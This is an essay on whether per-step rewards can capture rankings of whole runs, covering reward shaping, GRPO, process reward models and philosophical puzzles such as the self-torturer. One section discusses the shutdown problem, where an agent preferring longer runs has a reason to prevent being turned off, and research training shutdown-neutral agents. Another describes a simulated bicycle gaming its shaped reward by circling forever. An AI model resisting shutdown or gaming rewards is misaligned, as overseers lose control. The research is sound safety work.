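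Abel and Ho describe this trade-off by comparing goals to sentences. A reward is part of the sentence's form, and the ranking of policies is its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards combine into values and how values rank policies. On this view, different forms can have the same meaning but differ in how easily an agent can plan or learn with them. Markov rewards remain attractive because they suit dynamic programming, a family of efficient methods that compute a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

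A reward that depends on the whole history is a step judgment only in form, because the judge has to evaluate the entire run so far, with and without the step. If the reward depends only on a short summary of the past, the judge doesn't have to rank long runs first. For example, a judge can decide that the midnight copy should go to drive B when the noon copy is on drive A, and apply that judgment every day. It makes sense to call this a step judgment as long as somebody can list in advance the few facts about the past that matter. A language-model agent usually has the transcript of its run, so memory may not be the obstacle, but the judge still has to know which parts of the transcript should affect the score.

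### A ranking with deliberate gaps

All these rewards rank every pair of runs, because any two returns are comparable. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that some agents should lack preferences between certain runs, because an agent that prefers longer runs has a reason to prevent people from turning it off. Under Thornley's condition, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates, an agent has a preference between two runs only if they have the same length.

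This is a deliberate violation of completeness, and the unranked pairs can't be treated as ties. Suppose a short run S ties with a long run L, and L+ is a slightly better run of the same length as L. By transitivity, L+ is better than S, so the agent prefers a longer run to a shorter one. If S and L are unranked instead, S and L+ can be unranked too. No return can express such a ranking, because it would have to give S the same value as both L and L+, even though L+ is better than L.

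The training method therefore aims for behavior consistent with the gaps, using a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories (DReST). Over a series of attempts, the agent earns less for run lengths it has already chosen often, so it does best by varying them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes tests by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in gridworlds, small simulated grids where agents could change the length of a run by moving onto a button. The researchers measured *neutrality*, which is highest when every available length is equally likely, and *usefulness*, which is how well the agent does given the length of the run. Agents trained with DReST came close to the best possible score on both.

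The results show that simple agents can learn the behavior, but it is unusually easy to define in gridworlds, because the designer knows which run lengths are available and how much an agent could achieve within each. Both would be hard to determine for an agent that repairs software. DReST is also not a Markov reward within a single run, because the same steps earn different amounts depending on the lengths of earlier runs.

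## Deriving step scores from a ranking of whole plans

The theorems on rewards address whether any step scores fit a given ranking of runs. Developers can also construct such scores by valuing finished runs and then dividing each run's value among its steps. These scores always agree with the ranking of whole runs, but nobody can find them by looking at the steps alone.

### Dividing up the value of a run

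The method averages the values of finished runs, so those values must be cardinal. The value at each intermediate point of a run is the expected value of the finished run, given what has happened so far. A step's score is the change in this expected value. Xi and colleagues call this change progress.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. A successful fix is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0.

| Step | Expected final value after it | Score |
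|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 0.4 | |
| Reads the error log | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Edits the wrong function | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Undoes the edit and repairs the right function | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Submits the fix, and all tests pass | 1 | +0.2 |

As in the example of posting a comment, the intermediate values cancel, so the scores add up to the final value minus the starting value, here 0.6. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping:

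(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) + (v₄ − v₃) = v₄ − v₀

If the tests had failed, the last score would have been −0.8 and the total −0.4. All runs of the same task have the same starting value, so their totals rank them exactly as their final values do. Totals from different tasks are not comparable in this way, because a successful run that starts with a 90% chance of success totals only 0.1.

The totals can be right even if forecasts in the middle of a run are wrong, because those errors only move credit from one step to another. If the judge had put the chance at 0.6 after the wrong edit, that step would have scored +0.1 and the next one +0.2, but the total would still be 0.6. The scores also have a natural zero, which comparisons between steps lack. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged scores 0, so an agent gains nothing by adding idle steps.

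Like the scores here, the history-dependent reward of Bowling and colleagues telescopes, but it is based on the value of the unfinished run as it stands rather than the value of the point where the run will probably end.

### Shaping rewards

Developers often add step rewards to an existing reward to guide the agent. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 for each move between positions in the right direction. Going forward now earns 2 and going back still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it does best by never reaching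 the goal. This happened in an experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

The remedy is to charge for moving back what the agent earned for moving forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The developer chooses any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the additional reward

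F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions make each forward move worth 2 and each backward move worth −4. Going forward and back costs 2, as it did before the developer added anything.

The proof is another telescoping sum. Over a whole run, the discounted additional rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

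Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) if the run either goes on forever with discounting or ends in a state with potential 0. The first state does not depend on what the agent does, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

The bug-fixing scores are a special case in which the developer keeps the outcome reward and adds shaping rewards, using the expected final value as the potential and setting the potential of every finished run to 0. The last step, for example, earns 1 for the outcome and loses the potential of 0.8, so it scores 0.2. Setting the final potential to 0 matters even for runs that hit their time limit, because an agent that could keep its last potential might learn to reach a promising state and stop there.

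Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition: without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around every loop that returns to its starting state. Scores that a judge gives to each action separately need not meet this condition. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026), for instance, has a language model rate every action from 0 to 10 and adds up the ratings, but nothing makes the ratings of an action and its reversal sum to zero.

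Any potential is safe, but some help more than others. If the potential of each state equals the best expected return from there, the best action in every state earns 0 on average and all others earn less, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. Developers rarely know these values, but rough estimates can work. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, as Klassen describes it, an agent crossed a grid on which 80% of its moves went as intended. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10. In another test, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

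### The score depends on who finishes the run

A forward-looking score depends on the policy that finishes the run, as in Zhang and colleagues' estimates. Changing that policy can reverse which of two steps scores higher.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses a small example that also fits software repair. An agent first chooses between rewriting a module and patching it, and then finishes the job carefully or carelessly. A careful rewrite is worth 1 and a careless one 0, while a careful patch is worth 2/3 and a careless one 1/2. Rewriting is therefore the better first step if the agent will finish carefully, and patching is better if it will finish carelessly. The two first steps can't be ranked without specifying how the agent will finish.

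Suppose the developer estimates step scores by watching a careless agent that always chooses the rewrite, and uses them to train a new agent. The table compares the sums of these progress scores with those of promise, the expected value after each step.

| Plan | True value | Sum of promise | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Rewrite, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
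| Patch, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Patch, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of promise chooses the careful patch and loses 1/3. The sum of progress equals every plan's true value, even though the scores come from a careless agent.

Jia and colleagues proved that this holds generally. They call progress the *advantage* and measure it under some reference policy. For any new policy, the expected sum of advantages equals that policy's true value minus the reference policy's value. The reference policy's value is the same for every new policy, so the best policy under the advantages is also the best under the original reward. If the developer has only estimates of the advantages, the possible loss grows with the estimation error and the length of the run.

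With this result, step scores rank whole plans correctly but can still misrank single steps. Patching still scores 1/2 and rewriting still scores 0, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring step at each point will start with the patch and miss the best plan. To find that plan, it has to look ahead to the larger gain from finishing carefully after a rewrite. Picking the highest-scoring step each time works if the reference policy is already the best one, though a developer who knows the best policy has little need for step scores. With that reference policy, rewriting scores 0 and patching scores −1/3.

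### Step scores hidden in outcome training

Language models that solve problems in many steps usually receive a reward only for the outcome, and several methods derive step scores from it. *AutoPSV* (2024), one of the earlier methods, trains a scoring model on whole solutions labeled right or wrong, so it needs no labels for single steps. The paper proves that an ideally trained model's score for an unfinished solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. The method uses large relative drops in this score to locate the first error.

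Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, does something similar without any scoring model for steps. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution gets one outcome reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and credits the result equally to every token, or piece of text, in the solution. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that this is equivalent to training with a process reward. When several solutions begin with exactly the same tokens, the effect is as if that shared opening had its own reward, equal to the mean outcome reward of those solutions.

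The proof relies on the fact that identical tokens after identical text change the model in the same direction, so only the total credit they receive matters. That total is the same whether each solution contributes its own credit or all of them contribute their average. The mean outcome estimates how promising the opening is, but GRPO does not add up these estimates along a solution, so it avoids the double counting in the rewrite-or-patch example. The proof assumes one update per batch of solutions and a common variant of the algorithm that weights all tokens equally.

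Sullivan and Koller trained a small model on mathematics problems and found that at least two solutions shared an opening in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. The shared opening could be only a few tokens long, so we can infer little from these figures about how detailed the hidden step scores are. The shared part grew as training went on.

A step's hidden score also depends on what follows it. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, six solutions earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The mean for that opening is 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely even though the best solution starts with it. They tested this with a small language model that chose left or right four times in a row. One path earned 1, paths that shared its beginning earned a negative reward, and all others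 earned 0.7. In one setting, where the negative reward was −1 and only the first turn was shared, models trained with GRPO never took the best path in the last 50 training steps, although some had found it earlier. Dividing each token's credit by the number of solutions that share it raised the rate of taking the best path to 75%. This correction stops the algorithm from counting the same low score several times, but it does not make the opening's score positive.

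### Making every intermediate score a forecast

Reward models trained on people's comparisons usually score a whole response at its last token. They also produce numbers at earlier tokens, but ordinary training does not use these, so they are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes temporally coherent reward modeling, which trains every intermediate score to predict the final one.

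The method adds two penalties to the usual training objective: the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the squared difference between each score and the next. A squared penalty is smallest when the prediction is the average outcome. For example, if three of four responses with the same opening end with a score of 1 and the fourth ends with 0, the best prediction for that opening is 0.75. With ideal training, each score is therefore the expected final score given the text so far, and the change at each token is that token's contribution. These changes add up to the final score, but so do the changes in an ordinary reward model's noisy intermediate scores, so the improvement is that the intermediate scores now forecast the final one.

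To measure it, Nikulkov had models predict which of two responses was better after reading only the first half of each. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the share of correct predictions rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete responses hardly changed (92.6% before, 92.5% after). Some small models improved much less. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

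Nikulkov acknowledges that such a score measures the outcome expected if the opening is continued as in the training data, not the opening's intrinsic quality. In tests, the scores only approximated the true expectations, with smaller errors later in the response. When a language model trains against such a reward model, its continuations drift away from the training data, though this drift did no visible harm in Nikulkov's experiments.

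Implicit process reward models, which Lifan Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, get step scores from the form of the reward itself. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the probability that a trained model gives the response and π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The developer trains π so that this reward matches judgments of whole responses. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the reward splits into one term per token. A step that the trained model finds twice as likely as the reference model does, for example, scores log 2, or about 0.69.

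This split makes judgments of complete responses less accurate. In Nikulkov's comparison, the implicit models judged them correctly 78% to 84% of the time, about 6 to 11 percentage points below ordinary reward models of the same size. The implicit models judged half-finished responses better than the temporally coherent models did when the base model was small, but not when it was large. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the two methods averaged 43.2 and 44.9 out of 100. A model trained on step labels scored 78.3, but it was nine times as large, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

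### Whether step labels are needed at all

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the extra information in step labels gives a smaller advantage over a single total for each run than it seems to. Their procedure takes runs with known totals and searches for step rewards whose sums fit those totals as closely as possible. The developer can then use the fitted rewards in place of step labels.

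Errors in the fitted rewards may cancel within a run. For example, the rewards might overrate the first half by 5, underrate the second half by 5, and still match the total. Such errors don't affect the ranking of policies if many runs pass through the same middle state. The data will then include different first halves followed by different second halves, so the fit can stay close only if it overrates nearly all the first halves by the same amount and underrates the second halves to match. These errors also cancel in new combinations of the halves.

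For a policy π, Jia and colleagues bound the difference between its true value and its value under the fitted rewards by a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy π. It is the largest factor by which π takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data, so it concerns single steps rather than whole runs. Suppose the data come from random choices between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the state records only the time. A policy that always makes the same choices takes each action at most twice as often as the data do, but it produces its particular run about a million times as often, and the earlier analysis would have used that larger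 factor.

The guarantee still weakens as runs get longer, since doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many runs for the same bound. It also assumes that the true value of a run is a sum of Markov rewards, so it doesn't help with goals such as keeping two backups on different drives. The most serious limitation is that when a language model's state is the whole text so far, different runs rarely reach the same state. Jia and colleagues note that covering the steps then becomes essentially as hard as covering whole runs. The theorem's case against step labels is therefore strong for a robot whose state is its position, but much weaker for a language model agent of this kind.

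### What people judge when they compare parts of runs

Developers often learn rewards by showing people two short segments of behavior and asking which is better. The standard method assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people go by *regret* instead, meaning how far the segment falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have certain results, the regret of a segment is

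V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the best return available from a state. The formula is a telescoping sum of the regrets of single steps.

Ranking segments by their sum of rewards can give the opposite answer to ranking them by regret. In one example, the first segment shows a car speeding toward a wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because the crash comes after the segment ends, but the second has lower regret.

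To find out which assumption fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. After practicing, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

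Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did. Cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a 57% probability to the person's actual choice, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well. But when the difference in summed reward was held at one of two fixed values, people still tended to favor the segment that improved the vehicle's position more, which summed reward alone cannot explain.

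The evidence comes from one simple game whose rewards the participants had learned in advance. The regret model also assumes that people can recognize good behavior, which is harder for an unfamiliar task. The evidence still suggests that people who judge part of a run already consider what could happen in the rest of it.

The assumed model of how a judge forms preferences affects what a learner can infer from them. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and the safe option earns 0. A judge who compares summed rewards without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would no longer be worth taking. A judge who goes by regret evaluates the decision to gamble, so their preferences would change with the prize. When segments have equal lengths, comparisons of summed reward also don't determine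 where zero lies on the reward scale, and neither do comparisons of single steps. Adding 2 to every reward leaves these comparisons unchanged but can turn a reward of −1 per step into +1, so that the agent avoids the goal to keep moving.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people's preferences are based on regret but the learner assumes they are based on summed reward. The learner then estimates the advantage of each action under the best policy and treats it as a reward. If the estimates are exact, the same policies remain optimal whatever the discount factor, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less.

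Estimates from limited data have errors, however, so the best action in some states may get a score above or below 0. If the scores around a loop add up to even slightly more than 0, the agent gains by circling forever, as the bicycle did. Knox and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of taking the action with the highest score in each state and never adding the scores up. Errors can still lead to a wrong choice, but they no longer accumulate around a loop. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the summed-reward model is still attractive because it makes learning a reward simpler and much existing research builds on it.

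The same confusion may explain why developers typically train a chat model to maximize the score of each reply separately, without adding the scores of later replies in the conversation. This would ignore everything that happens after the reply if the score were a reward. But Knox and colleagues suggest that the score is an advantage, in which case the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account.

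## Thought experiments in which good steps make a bad whole

Philosophers test conditions such as transitivity and separability on imagined cases. Each condition is meant to hold in every possible case, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, at least for people who share the judgment behind the example and take the case as described. But a counterexample does not show how common such cases are, or what should replace the condition.

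### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man wearing a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week he may try out and compare different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or move it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never move it back.

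Every week he seems to have a good reason to advance, because he gets $10,000 and can't feel any difference between neighboring settings. But settings far apart feel very different, and at the highest ones he would gladly give up his whole fortune, which reaches $10 million by setting 1,000, to return to 0. The pain need not be intense at any one moment. As White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, it could ruin his life by never stopping.

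The man's preferences are not transitive. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. If his preferences were transitive, he would also prefer 1,000 to 0, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. So no formula that gives each setting a number can reproduce his preferences.

White gives an everyday version. One more doughnut makes practically no difference to a person's weight, health or bank account, however many they have already eaten. But eating one every time they walk past the shop does make a difference, and the pleasure isn't worth it.

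### Differences too small to notice

One explanation is that some of the weekly judgments are wrong. Suppose each $10,000 is worth 1 point to the man and the pain at setting n subtracts n²/500 points.

| Setting | Money | Pain | Total | Effect of the next advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.998 |
| 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 | −0.002 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | −1.002 |
| 750 | 750 | 1,125 | −375 | −2.002 |
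| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | none |

Here the best setting is 250, and every advance beyond it makes him worse off. Each advance adds only a little pain, and even the last adds only about 4 points to a final total of 2,000. If he treats these small increases as zero, he counts every advance as a gain of 1 point. He then expects a net gain of 1,000 points at the last setting, but he actually has a net loss of 1,000.

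Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defended a diagnosis of this kind in 1997, as Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) describe in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. In Arntzenius and McCarthy's version, the self-torturer tries the settings in different orders and describes each experience as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. The lowest and highest settings get different descriptions, so how often he uses each description must change somewhere between neighboring settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. They argue that he should take this as evidence of a difference in pain, and that the additional pain will eventually outweigh the money.

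Quinn wanted a case in which nobody could detect a difference between neighboring settings even indirectly, by comparing both with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman show that this is impossible. If setting 0 feels the same as 1, and no third setting reveals a difference between 1 and 2, then 0 must also feel the same as 2. By the same argument, 0 must feel the same as 3, and so on up to 1,000, which contradicts Quinn's story.

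In 2006, Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore suggested that people rely on a misleading mental shortcut when they judge that money always makes up for a small difference in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that people often correct such mistakes once they see that their choices go in a circle, whereas nobody seems to know how to correct the self-torturer's preferences. This reply is not decisive, because a self-torturer who knows that he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000 can infer that at least one advance is a mistake without being able to tell which.

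Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a case without gradual build-up of harm. Each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer and gives the same pleasure, so the smoker faces an identical choice every time. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a smoker with stable preferences should smoke either every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think someone could reasonably smoke a few and then quit.

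The standard theory has an answer to this. If each cigarette carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer, 200,000 cigarettes carry an 86% risk. If the pleasure of one cigarette outweighed its risk, the pleasure of 200,000 would outweigh twice the harm of getting cancer. Someone who finds that absurd should conclude that not even one cigarette is worth its risk. Smoking ten is then a mistake, but such a small one that it hardly seems irrational.

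If this diagnosis is right, lifting judgments from single steps to whole plans works in principle, and the fault lies in the judgments of the steps. Scores that round small harms to zero will mislead, however carefully someone adds them up. Judging larger blocks of steps would help. In the example, going from setting 300 to setting 400 adds 100 points of money and 140 points of pain, and the man may well feel a difference of that size.

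### Plans and vague projects

Quinn thought that the self-torturer's preferences could be reasonable. He proposed that the man should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something he had not anticipated. Chrisoula Andreou and Michael Bratman have also proposed solutions based on plans. Bratman argues that the man should keep to his plan because, if he passes his chosen stopping point, he can expect to slide all the way to the last setting and regret it.

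Tenenbaum and Raffman reject this approach. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26. He prefers 26, and it is still quite bearable, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Even without a plan, a rational person also has good reason to expect to stop before agony.

White objects that plans can't explain every case. A man who never makes a plan and ends up at 1,000 has broken no rule about keeping to plans, but he has clearly gone wrong. His main mistake wasn't failing to plan, either, because another man without a plan might stop in time.

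Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Finishing the book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is necessary. By contrast, if you plan to buy milk on the way home and have passed six of the seven shops on your route, you have to stop at the seventh. The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain, and no single advance ruins the second.

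Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. The self-torturer has to stop in time, so at some settings he may turn down the money even though the next setting looks better when he compares only those two. He may do this only because he faces a series of offers. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and receives a single offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. They think he should accept, even if he is already in as much pain as a self-torturer who could sensibly stop. Similarly, a self-torturer with amnesia, who remembers no earlier offers and expects no later ones, seems rational even if he ends up in agony.

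Whether this amounts to a new theory of rationality depends partly on the sorites paradox, an old puzzle about vagueness. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing nearly all of them does. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's problem is different because he must also weigh pain against money at each step. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this argument fails for the self-torturer and does not extend to most other vague projects.

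White proposes judging the man's choices by the plans that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he adopted one.

On all these accounts, the comparisons of neighboring settings may all be correct and still not determine how far to go, so somebody has to evaluate whole plans first. The accounts differ on whether a single step can be a mistake. One answer is that if the man planned to stop at 250, advancing to 251 is a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman would not call any single advance a mistake, so a judge who agreed with them could fault the run as a whole but could not say which step to penalize.

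### Two lives with the same moments

The self-torturer's preferences form a cycle. In other cases the ranking of wholes is transitive, but judgments of the parts don't determine it. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), Velleman compared two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by midlife disasters and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other.

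Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) calls this idea the shape of a life hypothesis. The hypothesis conflicts with the theorem of Kahneman and colleagues, under which only the time spent at each level of well-being matters.

Preferring the improving life does not by itself conflict with separability, because giving more weight to later moments is enough to produce that preference. Suppose the two halves of the improving life rate 2 and 8, and those of the declining life 8 and 2. If the second half counts double, the improving life scores 18 and the declining life 12. Michael Slote suggested in the 1980s that people do give more weight to what happens late in life.

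Velleman argues that timing is not the real reason. Suppose a politician can have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that he would be indifferent until he knew whether the success came at "the top of a chute or the top of a ladder".

Velleman then describes pairs of lives that are equally good at every moment:

- A politician's years of struggle end in an election victory, or they end because he wins the lottery and retires.
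- Someone suffers a misfortune and learns from it, or suffers it and then reads an encyclopedia.
- Ten troubled years of marriage mature into a happy one, or end in divorce and a happy second marriage.

In each pair he judges the first life better, because later events give the earlier hardship a point. If he is right, no formula based only on the ratings of moments and their order can rank these lives correctly, because both lives in a pair have the same ratings in the same order.

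Separability fails for similar reasons. Ten years of political struggle may be a better prelude to winning high office than ten slightly more pleasant years of private life, because the struggle makes the victory a reward. But if the same person wins the lottery instead, the private years are better, since the struggle would have been for nothing.

Velleman claims only that "the improving life is better" is a reasonable judgment to consider, whereas additivity would rule it out in advance. That is a good argument against treating additivity as true by definition, but it does not prove additivity false, because a reasonable judgment can be mistaken. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano (2025) argue that this one is mistaken because people who prefer the improving life play down the advantages of early success and exaggerate those of late success.

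### Does the order change the moments?

Defenders of addition can reply that the order of events changes the value of the moments. Someone who remembers early hardship may enjoy late success more, and readers may assume that an adult's joys and miseries are deeper than a child's. The moments in the two lives would then not be equal. Kahneman and colleagues defended addition similarly, saying that the rating of an afternoon walk already reflects how tired the morning has left the walker.

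This reply changes Velleman's example instead of answering it, because the ratings should already include the effects of memory and anticipation. If the ratings are still equal, the preference for the improving life needs another explanation. The reply does weaken the evidence from intuition, since readers may fail to imagine the moments as equal. Velleman doubts this. He thinks people who prefer the improving life would say that getting better is preferable to getting worse, not that old age is more intense than childhood.

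A bolder version of the reply is that later success makes earlier moments better, so that struggle leading to victory was better for the person at the time than struggle leading nowhere. This answers the case, because the lives in each pair no longer have equal totals. But Velleman finds it highly counterintuitive. People may say that a happy adulthood made up for a hard childhood, but not that it made the childhood less hard.

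This version has the same drawback for lifting as progress scores do, since the ratings would add up only because someone had already judged the whole life.

Velleman's explanation is that a judgment of how well someone is doing at one moment leaves out how that moment interacts with others. He compares this with judging how unusual a person is. Someone with red hair and a hot temper would count as doubly unusual if we combined separate judgments of their looks and personality. But if the two traits usually go together, the combination is not so rare.

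Velleman goes further in the case of animals. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time and so can't care about one sequence of moments more than another. He concludes that the cow's good and bad moments don't add up to anything. On this view, there is no correct ranking of two such sequences by how good they are for the cow.

### Organic unities

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore claimed more generally that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. One of his examples was the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness has little value, but the two together have a great deal. Velleman mentions Michael Stocker's observation that the value of a life fits Moore's description.

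Moore held that a part has the same value in every whole. His claim therefore differs from the reply that the order of moments changes the moments themselves. The additional value belongs to the whole rather than to any part, so it cannot be calculated even from a complete and correct list of the parts' values.

Some organic unities cause no trouble for a ranking. The product of positive values, for example, usually differs from their sum but is still separable. Trouble arises when the same part improves one whole and worsens another. Moore thought that punishment could work this way. Wickedness and pain are both bad, but a state of affairs in which a wicked person suffers punishment may be less bad than one in which they escape it. The same pain would only make things worse if the person were innocent. People who share this judgment have to give up separability, but those who think punishment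 is good only for its effects, such as deterring crime, can keep it.

### Professor Procrastinate

In the last kind of case, everyone agrees on the ranking of whole plans but not on the first step. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. According to the entry, Holly Smith introduced the example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in 1986. The values in the table are added here for illustration.

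| Plan | Result for the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and write the comments | First-rate job offer | 10 |
| Decline | Mediocre comments from someone else, second-rate job offer | 5 |
| Accept and write nothing | No job offer | 0 |

Procrastinate can write the comments but would not write them after accepting. The best plan is therefore to accept and then write them, but accepting would lead to the worst result.

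The ranking of plans is transitive, but the case lacks a fixed continuation, an agreed assumption about what follows the first step. Accepting is worth 10 if Procrastinate then writes and 0 otherwise. The choice between rewriting and patching a module, in the example from Jia and colleagues, had the same structure. There, a developer could simply pick a policy for finishing the job, whereas philosophers disagree about which continuation we should assume.

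*Actualists* judge an act by what the agent would actually do afterward, so they think Procrastinate should decline. *Possibilists* consider an act obligatory if it belongs to the best series of acts open to the agent over a lifetime, so they think Procrastinate should accept.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to disaster, since Procrastinate would have to agree to comment no matter how much harm the missing comments would do. It also seems to give bad advice, since a friend who knows that Procrastinate won't write should surely recommend declining. Possibilists answer that the best advice is not always true. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Possibilists can also say that Procrastinate has a duty to accept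 and write, along with a conditional duty to decline if no comments will follow.

The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people for their own faults. Procrastinate escapes the duty to help just by being unreliable. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he should kill one person today.

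Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Apathetic Andy could play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and give to charity tomorrow in either case. The two plans are equally good, but he would in fact give only if he read Singer first. Possibilists have to permit the video games, because they are part of one of the best plans.

Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, accepted both verdicts on Procrastinate. In a passage that the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, they separate the question of how to evaluate options from the question of which to compare. Procrastinate should decline if the options are accepting and declining, but should accept and write if the options are whole sequences of acts. They therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

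Nobody can decline and also accept and write, so Procrastinate seems bound to violate one of the two obligations. The post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer. Procrastinate ought to decline only because accepting would produce no comments. If Procrastinate did accept and write, accepting would produce comments, and the obligation to decline would disappear.

Jackson and Pargetter hold that the best plan can contain a step that is worse than one of its alternatives, and that both judgments are correct. Possibilists avoid this mismatch by deriving each step's value from the best plan. But an agent who follows the possibilist judgment about the first step and not the later ones can end up worse off than one who ignores them all.

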